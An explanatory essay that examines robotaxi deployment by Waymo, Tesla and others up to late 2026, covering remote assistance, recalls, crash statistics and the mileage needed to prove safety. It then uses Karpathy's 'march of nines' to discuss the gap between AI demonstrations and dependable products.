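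Tesla's service spread quickly in the second half of the year. By November 19 it was carrying passengers in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. All eight cities are in Texas or Florida, where Tesla faced fewer legal obstacles than in other states. The two-seat Cybercab started in Austin in September and reached Dallas in November, and Tesla planned to introduce it in Miami on December 10. Tesla's taxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a website that combines public data with sightings by volunteers.

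Tesla's operating areas are sometimes larger than Waymo's. After an expansion in October, its Houston area covered about 250 square miles, by Lambert's comparison, while Waymo's covered 50 in September. But a company can serve a large area with few cars, and passengers may then wait a long time for one.

On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It did not say how many of those miles the cars had driven without an employee on board. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total could include supervised rides and even tests from before the service opened. If it includes rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where every Tesla taxi has a safety driver, then Tesla counted some driver-assisted miles as autonomous. Ten million is best read as an upper limit on the miles Tesla's taxis had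 driven unsupervised.

Kothari also noted that Tesla reached 10 million miles in under a year and a half, while Waymo took ten years. The comparison is too favorable to Tesla, because Waymo's count began with research cars and the ten years ended before it offered driverless rides to the general public. In late 2026, Waymo was driving 10 million miles in less than three weeks.

Zoox was much smaller than either. At the start of 2026 it served small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and gave free rides to people who had applied for them. That spring it announced larger service areas in both cities and tests in Austin and Miami.

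Much of the spread was outside the United States. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week on its Apollo Go service at the end of October 2025, more than half of Waymo's volume at the time. Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen that November and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. Chinese companies were also exporting the service. That autumn, WeRide obtained a permit in Abu Dhabi to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel.

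### What was still missing

According to Bloomberg's list, Waymo's operating areas totaled about 1,600 square miles in September 2026. The expansion in late October brought the total to roughly 1,850, slightly less than the land area of Delaware. The areas include the centers of several of the country's largest cities, so their population is very large for their size. Waymo serves both Dallas and Houston, but passengers cannot ride from one to the other.

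A company can have permission to operate in an area before its cars are there. In August, California's regulator approved a much larger Waymo territory covering 18 counties, and the number of census districts in the company's reports rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Waymo said it would open this territory gradually. Hubbard takes the larger number as a sign of where Waymo intends to operate, since the state does not publish where the rides took place.

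Snowy cities were another gap in coverage. In January 2026 Brooks noted that none of the ten cities Waymo planned for that year usually gets more than a dusting of snow, and that the company had made no promise about cities with deep snow. Waymo added Denver, which does get heavy snow, in September, but its first winter of service had barely begun by December. Fog had also stopped the taxis of Cruise, GM's former subsidiary, in their early days in San Francisco.

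There were no private cars that could run without a driver. Tesla had put its Cybercab on sale, but the car would run only with a $299-a-month subscription, and it was unclear how it would meet federal safety standards.

Waymo accounts for about 0.006% of the miles driven in America, or one mile in every 16,000. Its cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, a rate of 200 million a year, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Adding Tesla's 10 million miles hardly changes the result. If the rest of the country resembles California, nearly half of Waymo's miles have no passenger. Even if Waymo gets its 20,000 cars and each one drives as much as the present ones do, its share will be about one mile in 3,300.

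By this measure, a forecast that self-driving cars would replace ordinary driving by the early 2020s was wrong by a factor of thousands. The measure understates the accuracy of a forecast about taxis in particular cities, because most American driving is in private cars and far from anywhere Waymo operates.

### How a car gets help

Remote assistance usually starts when the software cannot determine with enough confidence how to handle a situation, such as a truck blocking the lane. The car slows or stops and sends camera images to an operations center, where an employee answers the software's query or marks where on the street the car should go. The software continues to detect people and vehicles on the way there.

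Brooks described what seems to have been such a case. In November 2025 a delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out over its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks feared it would hit the load and injure the delivery driver, so he walked toward the car until it backed away. It tried twice more. Then it waited, turned partly uphill, paused for a few seconds and drove off. He inferred that an employee had told the car which way to face, probably with a mouse click. He thought a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around at once.

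California's data suggest a much lower rate of remote assistance than the call every few miles that Brooks had heard about. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 206 miles). The count may leave out advice that a car receives without stopping, but the full rate would have to be dozens of times higher to match Brooks's figure.

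In the same data, the average California ride covered 4.25 miles with a passenger on board. If stops for remote assistance were spread evenly over all the miles the cars drove, about one ride in 50 included one. Hubbard's figure of about four stops per 100 rides is higher because it also counts stops by empty cars.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis can make money. Remote advice looks affordable based on the California numbers. Waymo's cars stopped for it about 1,760 times a day in the state. If each stop took an employee five minutes, about six people on duty around the clock could handle the average load from more than 2,000 cars. The company would need more people for busy hours, and the rate did not improve between the second and third quarters, so the work will grow with the miles driven.

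Robotaxis also need people on the street. Waymo uses an app called Honk to find workers who fix small problems with stuck cars, and pays around $20 for a task such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Tow truck operators use the same app. Other workers clean and charge the cars. Human taxi drivers do most of this work themselves, so a fair cost comparison has to include these workers as well as the remote assistants.

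### The San Francisco power cut

An average is a poor guide to what happens when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a small power outage began in San Francisco in the late morning. As it spread, Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests from cars to confirm how to cross at dark traffic lights. By nightfall large parts of the city were dark, and stationary Waymos were blocking many busy intersections.

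The company paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. Three days later it explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the service's early days, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. It was now updating the software to give its cars information about ongoing power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

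On a normal day, cars run into trouble at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a small staff can keep up. In a power cut, they all have the same problem within a few hours. Brooks guesses that Waymo had perhaps 1,000 cars on the road. If they had requested help at only one in ten of the 7,000 dark signals they crossed, they would have made 700 requests. At the rate California recorded in 2026, 1,000 cars would take most of an ordinary day to make that many.

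Brooks compares the confirmation request to a debugging feature, which engineers add for early tests and should no longer need once a product is in wide use. He objects that Waymo is solving the problem by removing a safety check. Waymo says the cars could already handle dark signals and the check was more cautious than necessary. To judge which description is better, outsiders would need to know how often the assistants corrected a car rather than confirmed its plan. If they almost always agreed with the car, removing the check makes little difference to safety.

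A stronger worry is that a disaster could also affect the people who help the cars. An earthquake could knock out the mobile phone network that connects the cars to Waymo's staff, and the workers who free stuck cars would have their own families to look after. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks replies that these people will already have more than enough to do in a disaster.

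### Whether a car that asks for help is autonomous

Waymo calls its rides "fully autonomous". Brooks thinks this misleads the public, because the cars depend on people whom passengers never see. He groups Waymo and Zoox with Cruise, which admitted that its staff had intervened a few percent of the time.

The usual reply, in line with SAE's definitions, is that giving occasional advice is not driving. A taxi driver who phones a dispatcher about a blocked street is still driving. The arrangement also differs from driver assistance when help fails to come. A Tesla may crash if the person supervising it stops paying attention. When Waymo's assistants fell behind in San Francisco, the cars stood still, which could have delayed an ambulance, but nobody had to take the wheel to prevent a collision.

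The reply is right about the driving itself, and the rate of about one stop in 206 miles supports it. Software that needed a person's judgment every few miles would be much closer to what Brooks describes. His complaint is fairer about the whole service, because a company has to keep enough people available for both an ordinary afternoon and a citywide emergency.

That dependence matters most for the family car people imagined in the 2010s. A taxi company can spread the cost of an operations center over thousands of cars that it owns and keeps near its depots. A carmaker that sold driverless cars to the public would have to offer similar help wherever its customers went, for as long as they kept the cars, or build software that didn't need it.

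## Why rare situations set the standard for driving alone

A car that drives without a human backup has to be about as reliable as a human driver, and people crash very rarely. A few thousand trouble-free miles are therefore weak evidence that a car can drive alone. Many of the remaining failures also come from situations so unusual that developers never planned for them. This helps explain why companies that gave impressive test rides in the 2010s still needed years to remove their safety drivers.

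### How seldom people crash

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, divides the number of crashes, injuries and deaths on US roads in 2013 by the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drove that year. The last column of the table converts these rates into nines, where each extra nine means ten times fewer failures. A driver who fails once in 100 miles has two nines per mile, and one who fails once in a million miles has six.

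| Event | Per 100 million miles | One every | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, including an estimate for unreported ones | 382 | 262,000 miles | 5.4 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 526,000 miles | 5.7 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 1.3 million miles | 6.1 |
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million miles | 8.0 |

The death rate has changed little since. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon's figure of more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo equates 270 million miles with just over 300 human lifetimes of driving, so one lifetime is roughly 900,000 miles. That works out to about one death per 100 lifetimes of driving.

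Crashes of any kind are about 350 times as common as deaths. A self-driving car could match human drivers on minor crashes and still be many times deadlier, because software fails differently from people. A tired person may drift out of a lane or brake late, while software can drive smoothly and at normal speed into a place where no car should be.

### What a perfect ride proves

An hour's ride through a city covers about 25 miles. A car a thousand times deadlier than a human driver would still finish 99.97% of such rides without killing anyone, compared with 99.99997% for the human. A passenger therefore learns almost nothing about the risk of death from one smooth ride.

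Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles would be enough. If a car causes r deaths per mile, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). Once that chance falls to 5%, a spotless record would be surprising for a car with a death rate of r or higher, so a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

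n = −ln(0.05) / r, or about 3 / r

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. One hour without a death at 25 miles per hour shows only that a car kills someone less often than about once every eight miles.

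The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because they must include no deaths. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and even a car ten times safer would have at least one about a quarter of the time. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock's larger figure is for showing that a car is better than people. If its true death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving the difference with 95% confidence. For an 80% chance it would need more than 11 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. The formula for this distance is:

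n = q × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − q))²

Here h is the human rate and q is the car's lower rate. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to the 80% chance of success. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so proving a small advantage takes a very large number of miles. For a car 5% safer than human drivers, the distance is 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for cars that are modestly safer than human drivers and can drive anywhere. Much safer cars would need far fewer miles to demonstrate the difference. Kalra and Paddock also assumed that the human death rate is known exactly and stays constant. They admitted that this was too generous, because the rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

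Google's test fleet, the most experienced of its time, had 55 cars and had been in 11 crashes. From 2009 to 2015, it drove itself about 1.3 million miles with safety drivers on board, less than one two-hundredth of the 275 million miles. When Ford and Lyft promised self-driving cars for 2021, nobody had driven far enough to know how the software's risk of a fatal crash compared with a person's, so nobody could tell from the test record how much work remained.

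The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same for the whole test. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that this is normally false, since developers keep changing the software and moving into new places. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, agreed but still found the calculation useful, because if a company's mileage would be too small even under ideal conditions, its claim is certainly too strong.

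The same contributor also thought Kalra and Paddock's approach was unrealistic because it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Before the first driverless trip, a developer will already have taken many precautions and has reasons to trust the design, and the road miles add to that trust. This is a fair correction, and it explains how a company can start a service before driving 275 million miles. But the company must then rely more on tests and simulations, which can cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

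### The long tail

Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car keeps meeting new ones. A simple model shows why this can make progress so slow.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles, and the chance that it meets a new kind of situation in the next mile is proportional to n^(−a). The exponent a measures how quickly new kinds of situations become rarer as the fleet drives more. To make them ten times rarer, the fleet has to multiply its total mileage by 10^(1/a), which is 10 if a is 1 and 100 if a is 0.5. The table starts from a fleet that has driven a million miles and meets a new kind of situation every 1,000 miles.

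| Something new every | Total miles if a = 1 | Total miles if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 miles | 10 million | 100 million |
| 100,000 miles | 100 million | 10 billion |

If one new situation in a thousand leads to a death and the software handles everything else perfectly, the fleet must meet a new situation no more than once in 92,000 miles to match the human death rate. It reaches that point after 92 million miles if a is 1, but only after about 8.5 billion if a is 0.5. Waymo was driving 200 million miles a year in late 2026. At that rate, 92 million miles would take less than six months and 8.5 billion would take more than 40 years.

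The exponent a depends on how the rare kinds are distributed. If there were only a few thousand kinds of situation, a fleet would soon have seen them all. But if the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common, the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer, and the pattern continues without end, then a is 0.5. If the frequencies fall more slowly, a is smaller and the wait is longer. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

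Koopman has argued for years that surprises on the road may well be heavy-tailed. If so, a company cannot reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure as it appears. Each fix addresses a situation that was unlikely to recur soon anyway, and a different situation causes the next failure. He concludes that a car also has to recognize when circumstances are unfamiliar and do something safe.

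The model is too pessimistic if software can cope with unfamiliar situations, as people usually do. A driver who has never seen a sofa on the freeway still knows to avoid it. Software that generalizes well can treat a sofa and a mattress as the same kind of situation, so it has fewer kinds to learn. Companies can also simulate rare situations, and a car that doesn't understand what it sees can stop and ask for help, though this works better on a quiet street than in the middle of a freeway.

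A large fleet often encounters rare events, which makes them easier to study and more urgent to solve. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in a February 2025 interview that the fleet encounters a once-in-a-lifetime event every week, or perhaps every month. Waymo's mileage supports this. By early 2026 its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, more than four lifetimes of human driving, so they would encounter a once-in-a-lifetime event about four times a week. An event ten times rarer would still occur every two or three weeks.

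This also fits Karpathy's view that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, even though it needs at least ten times as many miles as the last. A growing fleet covers those miles faster, but it doesn't reduce the work of understanding and fixing what goes wrong in the same way.

### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's recalls show what rare situations look like in practice. Companies often fix recalled driving software by updating the cars remotely, but they still have to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

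The most persistent problem involved school buses. Traffic must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may cross the road. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the next month.

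A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). A later update may have solved the problem, but some violations may have gone uncited.

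School buses are common, so Waymo could foresee that its cars would meet them. The defect concerned cars that slowed or stopped and then drove past, so in those cases the software had already responded to something in the scene. The hard part was making the cars keep waiting in every version of that scene. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and 25 recorded violations do not prove that Waymo's cars did so more often. But a fault in shared software can appear wherever the fleet drives, so it can endanger more children than one driver's bad habit.

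Freeway construction caused more trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen had entered closed work zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It resumed freeway driving at the end of July. Its cars were in eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

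On the last of those dates, three cars drove into a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Soon afterwards, another briefly used the shoulder of Highway 280 to try to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else.

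Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. Each appears to cover its whole fleet, which Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts at 4,488 vehicles. The freeway recall had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. None of the 11 autumn incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo was following the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6. A tester could easily leave out the case of an officer who disappears from view halfway through, which is much less obvious than the case of an officer directing traffic.

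NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo had issued another recall earlier in 2026 over flooding. The number of recalls alone is a poor measure of safety, since a company that drives more and reports more will have more of them. The repeated failures after a fix are more worrying because they suggest that Waymo had misjudged how many variants of the problem there were.

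### How Waymo's crashes compare with people's

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared the number of crashes its cars were in, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

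| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
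| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars do best at avoiding crashes that usually require someone to run a red light, misjudge a gap or leave the road. They do worst at avoiding rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of their injury crashes. This pattern is plausible because a careful car can do little about a person who follows too closely. Sudden braking by the robotaxis could also cause some of the rear-end crashes, and the totals include them whatever the cause.

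Waymo's improvement over human drivers looks smaller when measured in nines, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in crashes. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for people, a gain of about three quarters of a nine. For serious injuries the gain was about 1.3 nines, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

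The human figure of 3.77 is almost five times the national injury rate in *Driving to Safety*. The human figure counts each vehicle in a crash separately, includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to police, and comes from busy city streets. The figure for serious injuries has no adjustment for unreported crashes, which makes that comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo.

A common objection is that robotaxis drive on easier roads. Waymo answers that it used crash data from the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This addresses most of the problem, because crash rates vary widely between districts. However, the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also excludes freeway driving by both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's good record therefore does not cover freeway work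 zones, where its cars have done badly, or the ten or so cities it entered later.

Critics also object that Waymo compared its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars, so a careful driver might be just as safe. This can explain only part of the difference. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if serious crashes followed the same pattern, and all the crashes involving these factors were removed, human drivers would still have had about 27 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's three. How Waymo compares with an attentive, sober driver remains uncertain, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

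Some of the reduction in injury crashes may come from robotaxis having nobody inside to injure on the way to a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags open whether or not the car has passengers. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main explanation.

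A more serious weakness is that Waymo wrote the study itself, so the company that chose the method has a large interest in the result. It did not choose which injury crashes to count, because federal rules require every operator of driverless cars to report them. It also publishes the mileage and case numbers so that others can repeat the analysis, and its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. An outsider could therefore catch a simple error or omission. This is much more than most companies offer, but it does not replace a study by people whom Waymo neither employs nor works with.

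The insurance evidence comes closer to that. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains very little of the difference. These studies use a different kind of record and give a similar result, but they are only partly independent because Waymo employees took part in them.

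Self-driving cars can also have a low crash rate despite the school bus violations. Most cars that pass a stopped bus hit nobody, so the mistake may not show up in crash statistics until a car hits a child. Regulators therefore have to look at near misses as well.

### Why deaths come last

Waymo does not report a separate death rate, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. If its service were 80% less deadly than human driving, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing with 95% confidence that it was safer at all. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that total in early 2028, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned. The 580 million figure is a rough estimate based on the national death rate, but it is far below 11 billion miles because a big improvement is much easier to detect than a small one.

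Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. The reduction in serious injuries is encouraging, since many of the same mistakes cause both injuries and deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it leaves out any new kind that the software might cause.

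Past miles are also an imperfect guide to future safety because the cars share software. People make mistakes more or less independently, so a country's death rate changes slowly, but a faulty update could give thousands of cars the same dangerous fault overnight. Kalra and Paddock assume that the risk per mile stays the same, so their formulas can't account for such a change.

A separate dispute is whether companies should wait for the missing evidence. The neurosurgeon Schneier quotes compares robotaxis to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. *Driving Intelligence*, a book on autonomous vehicles, uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, saying that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries. The surgeon's argument is stronger where there is a proper comparison group, because doctors judge a drug by whether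 more people die with it than without it. But unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians have not agreed to take part. Schneier adds that people judge a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a driver, so they may not be satisfied with cars that are statistically as safe as human drivers.

### What Tesla's figures allow

Tesla's taxis had driven at most 10 million miles without supervision by December 2026, and probably fewer. If they had driven all 10 million without a death, the RAND formula would show only that their death rate was below about 30 per 100 million miles, or 27 times the human rate. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so having none could easily be luck.

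Human drivers would have nearly 40 ordinary injury crashes over 10 million miles, again by Waymo's benchmark, so that distance would be enough to tell whether Tesla's cars were much better or much worse than human drivers. Federal rules also require Tesla to report its driverless taxis' crashes. But outsiders can only count those crashes, and cannot work out a rate, without a figure for unsupervised miles in each city.

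Tesla's customers drive far more miles with the company's driver assistance than Tesla's taxis do, but the crash rate over those miles measures the software and its human supervisor together. Outsiders could judge how the car would do alone only if Tesla published how often people intervened and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

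## The view that self-driving shows a general gap between demonstration and product

Many people in AI take the late arrival of driverless cars as evidence that AI systems can work very well in demonstrations and still need years of work before anyone can rely on them unattended. The best-known holder of this view is Karpathy, who led the work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022. If he is right, the forecasters of the 2010s made a mistake that people will keep making about other AI products.

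### Karpathy's ride and the march of nines

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk, Karpathy recalled that a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a ride around Palo Alto, California, in 2013. They spent about half an hour on highways and city streets, and nobody had to correct the car. The ride made him think that self-driving was imminent. When he told Patel about it that October, he dated it to about 2014. Even counting from 2014, Waymo took six years to open a driverless service to the public anywhere, and ten to do so in San Francisco.

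Karpathy attributes the wait to what he calls a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He told Patel that Tesla gained "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there and that more remained. At that pace, each nine took 20 to 30 months, so a team starting from a 90% demonstration would need about seven to ten years to reach 99.999%, though Karpathy did not make this calculation himself.

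He applies the rule only where failure would do serious harm, and grants that many jobs are not like that. Someone who has an AI write a program for fun can put up with mistakes. But he thinks production software, the code that companies run for their customers, is as demanding as driving, because one security hole can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He considers software harder in one respect, because it involves thousands of tasks rather than one.

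Patel added that an AI agent would make a rare mistake sooner than a person because it writes code faster. If a programmer makes one catastrophic error in seven years, an agent with the same error rate per line that writes code 100 times as fast would make one about every 26 days.

In the talk, Karpathy was sure that self-driving would succeed. He advised programmers to build products in which AI does part of the work and a person checks it, so that the AI's share could grow over roughly the next decade. With Patel, he instead stressed how much was still missing from the cars. He said that they were few and uneconomical, and that they depended on people out of sight. He also admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, so California's figures on remote assistance are better evidence of how much the cars depend on people than his impression is.

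### Average scores and dependable performance

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked why AI had advanced so quickly in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. Her main answer was that researchers score AI on its average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to fail badly as rarely as people do. The table gives her rough estimates, converted into nines, with her percentages for driving and flying corrected because each had one nine too many.

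| Task | Failure | One failure in about | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Death | 10 billion decisions | 10 |
| Serving McDonald's customers | Racist outburst | 2.5 billion customers | 9.4 |
| Flying an airliner | Fatal crash | 1 billion chances to crash | 9 |
| Cosmetic surgery | Patient's death | 60 million chances to kill | 7.8 |
| Shooting as a hobby | Accidental death | 20 million shots | 7.3 |
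| AI text generation at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory | Failed output | 33,000 outputs | 4.5 |
| AI reading handwritten digits | Wrong digit | 1,000 images | 3 |

Vance had encountered the problem when she developed AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. The language model could not write any of the dialogue. People had to approve every spoken line in advance and build it into the system by hand.

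Ordinary benchmarks are too small to measure this kind of reliability. The handwriting test has 10,000 images, and by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, a perfect score would establish with 95% confidence only that a model makes fewer than about three errors per 10,000 images. That is an accuracy of about 99.97%, or three and a half nines. A handful of the images are also so ambiguous that even a perfect reader could not be sure of them.

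Several readers replied that Vance's figures exaggerate the gap. She assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, but most of those are easy to correct if wrong. If only one in a thousand could kill someone, human drivers have seven nines of reliability per dangerous decision instead of ten. Misreading a digit is also a very different failure from killing a person. A car that misreads one camera image gets another a fraction of a second later, and it can slow down in the meantime.

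Other readers gave some of the credit to the engineers who have spent a century designing roads and vehicles so that small human errors seldom kill. Surgeons likewise owe much of their record to better tools and procedures. AI developers can also add safeguards, such as testing code before anyone uses it, so the model does not have to provide all the reliability itself. These objections considerably reduce Vance's numbers, but they do not refute her main point that a high average score gives very little information about how often a system fails badly.

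### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for a general rule runs as follows:

1. A demonstration shows that a system usually works in conditions its makers chose.
2. A product that people leave unattended has to fail far less often, because its failures are costly.
3. Each further nine takes about as much work as the last, and that work takes years.
4. Most valuable uses of AI resemble driving in these respects.

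Anyone who accepts all four steps can conclude the strong claim, that most uses of AI will become dependable only about a decade after a good demonstration. The weak claim, that a good demonstration is little help in predicting when a dependable product will follow, needs only the first two steps.

Driving strongly supports the point about demonstrations. Karpathy now distrusts demonstrations, especially those prepared for him, and somewhat less those he can interact with himself. By that standard, many recent AI products give better evidence than his ride did. He noted in his talk that ChatGPT reached ordinary people almost overnight, and users who try a system on their own problems find faults that a presenter would not show them.

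Karpathy's own example from software shows that a product can also lag behind its demonstration for reasons unrelated to reliability. He had AI write the code for MenuGen, an app that creates pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. It ran on his laptop within a few hours, but he needed another week to add the logins, payments and public website that he had left out of the demonstration. He spent most of that week clicking through other companies' settings pages. MenuGen fits the weak claim, but a week's delay doesn't support the strong one.

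How many nines of reliability a product needs depends largely on whether someone checks its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and its result takes ten minutes to check. With a tool that gets it right 90% of the time, a person spends an average of 16 minutes, ten on checking and six on redoing the failures. With a tool that succeeds half the time, the average is 40 minutes, which is still less than an hour. These figures hold only if the person notices every error, which is optimistic, but they show how a tool with a single nine can be worth using. A robotaxi company cannot start with a product that needs a person to check it, because its business depends on removing the driver.

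### What equal work per nine would require

Karpathy stated his rule from memory, offered no measurements, and was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. Vance had said much the same three years earlier, also without measurements, but claimed only that each nine "typically" takes another unit of engineering effort.

The rule holds exactly only if each month of work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. With a long tail, that fraction shrinks, because each new fix addresses a smaller share of those left. Suppose that engineers fix one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and that compared with the first kind, the second is a quarter as common, the third a ninth, and the tenth a hundredth. The table compares this with a steady case in which every fix removes 1% of the remaining failures.

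| Failures left | Total fixes, steady case | Total fixes, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 6 |
| 1% | 460 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 920 | 6,000 |

In the long-tail case, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the one before. Progress is very fast at first and then very slow, so a demonstration would be even more misleading than Karpathy thinks. Each nine could still take the same amount of work if the work per fix fell tenfold from one nine to the next. Better tools might achieve that, as might neural networks that learn from one failure how to avoid many similar ones. Whether his rule holds depends on both how hard the task is and how fast engineers improve their methods.

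The rule also describes the work each nine takes, so a forecast has to convert that work into years. A company that puts twice as many engineers on a problem may reach its next nine in half the time, if they can divide the work. AI could shorten the time much more. Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automating AI research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If he is right, a nine could take as much work as before but be finished in a few months.

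Karpathy's own account of AI's history also fits poorly with the idea of steady progress. He told Patel that the field had gone through several sudden shifts. In his early years at the AI company OpenAI, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks the attempt was far too early, because the agent learned by trial and error and succeeded too rarely to learn much. Researchers later built much more capable agents on top of language models, which had already learned a great deal from text. Patching the first version would not have made it work, and once language models were available, nobody had to fix its failures one by one.

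### Which AI products resemble driving

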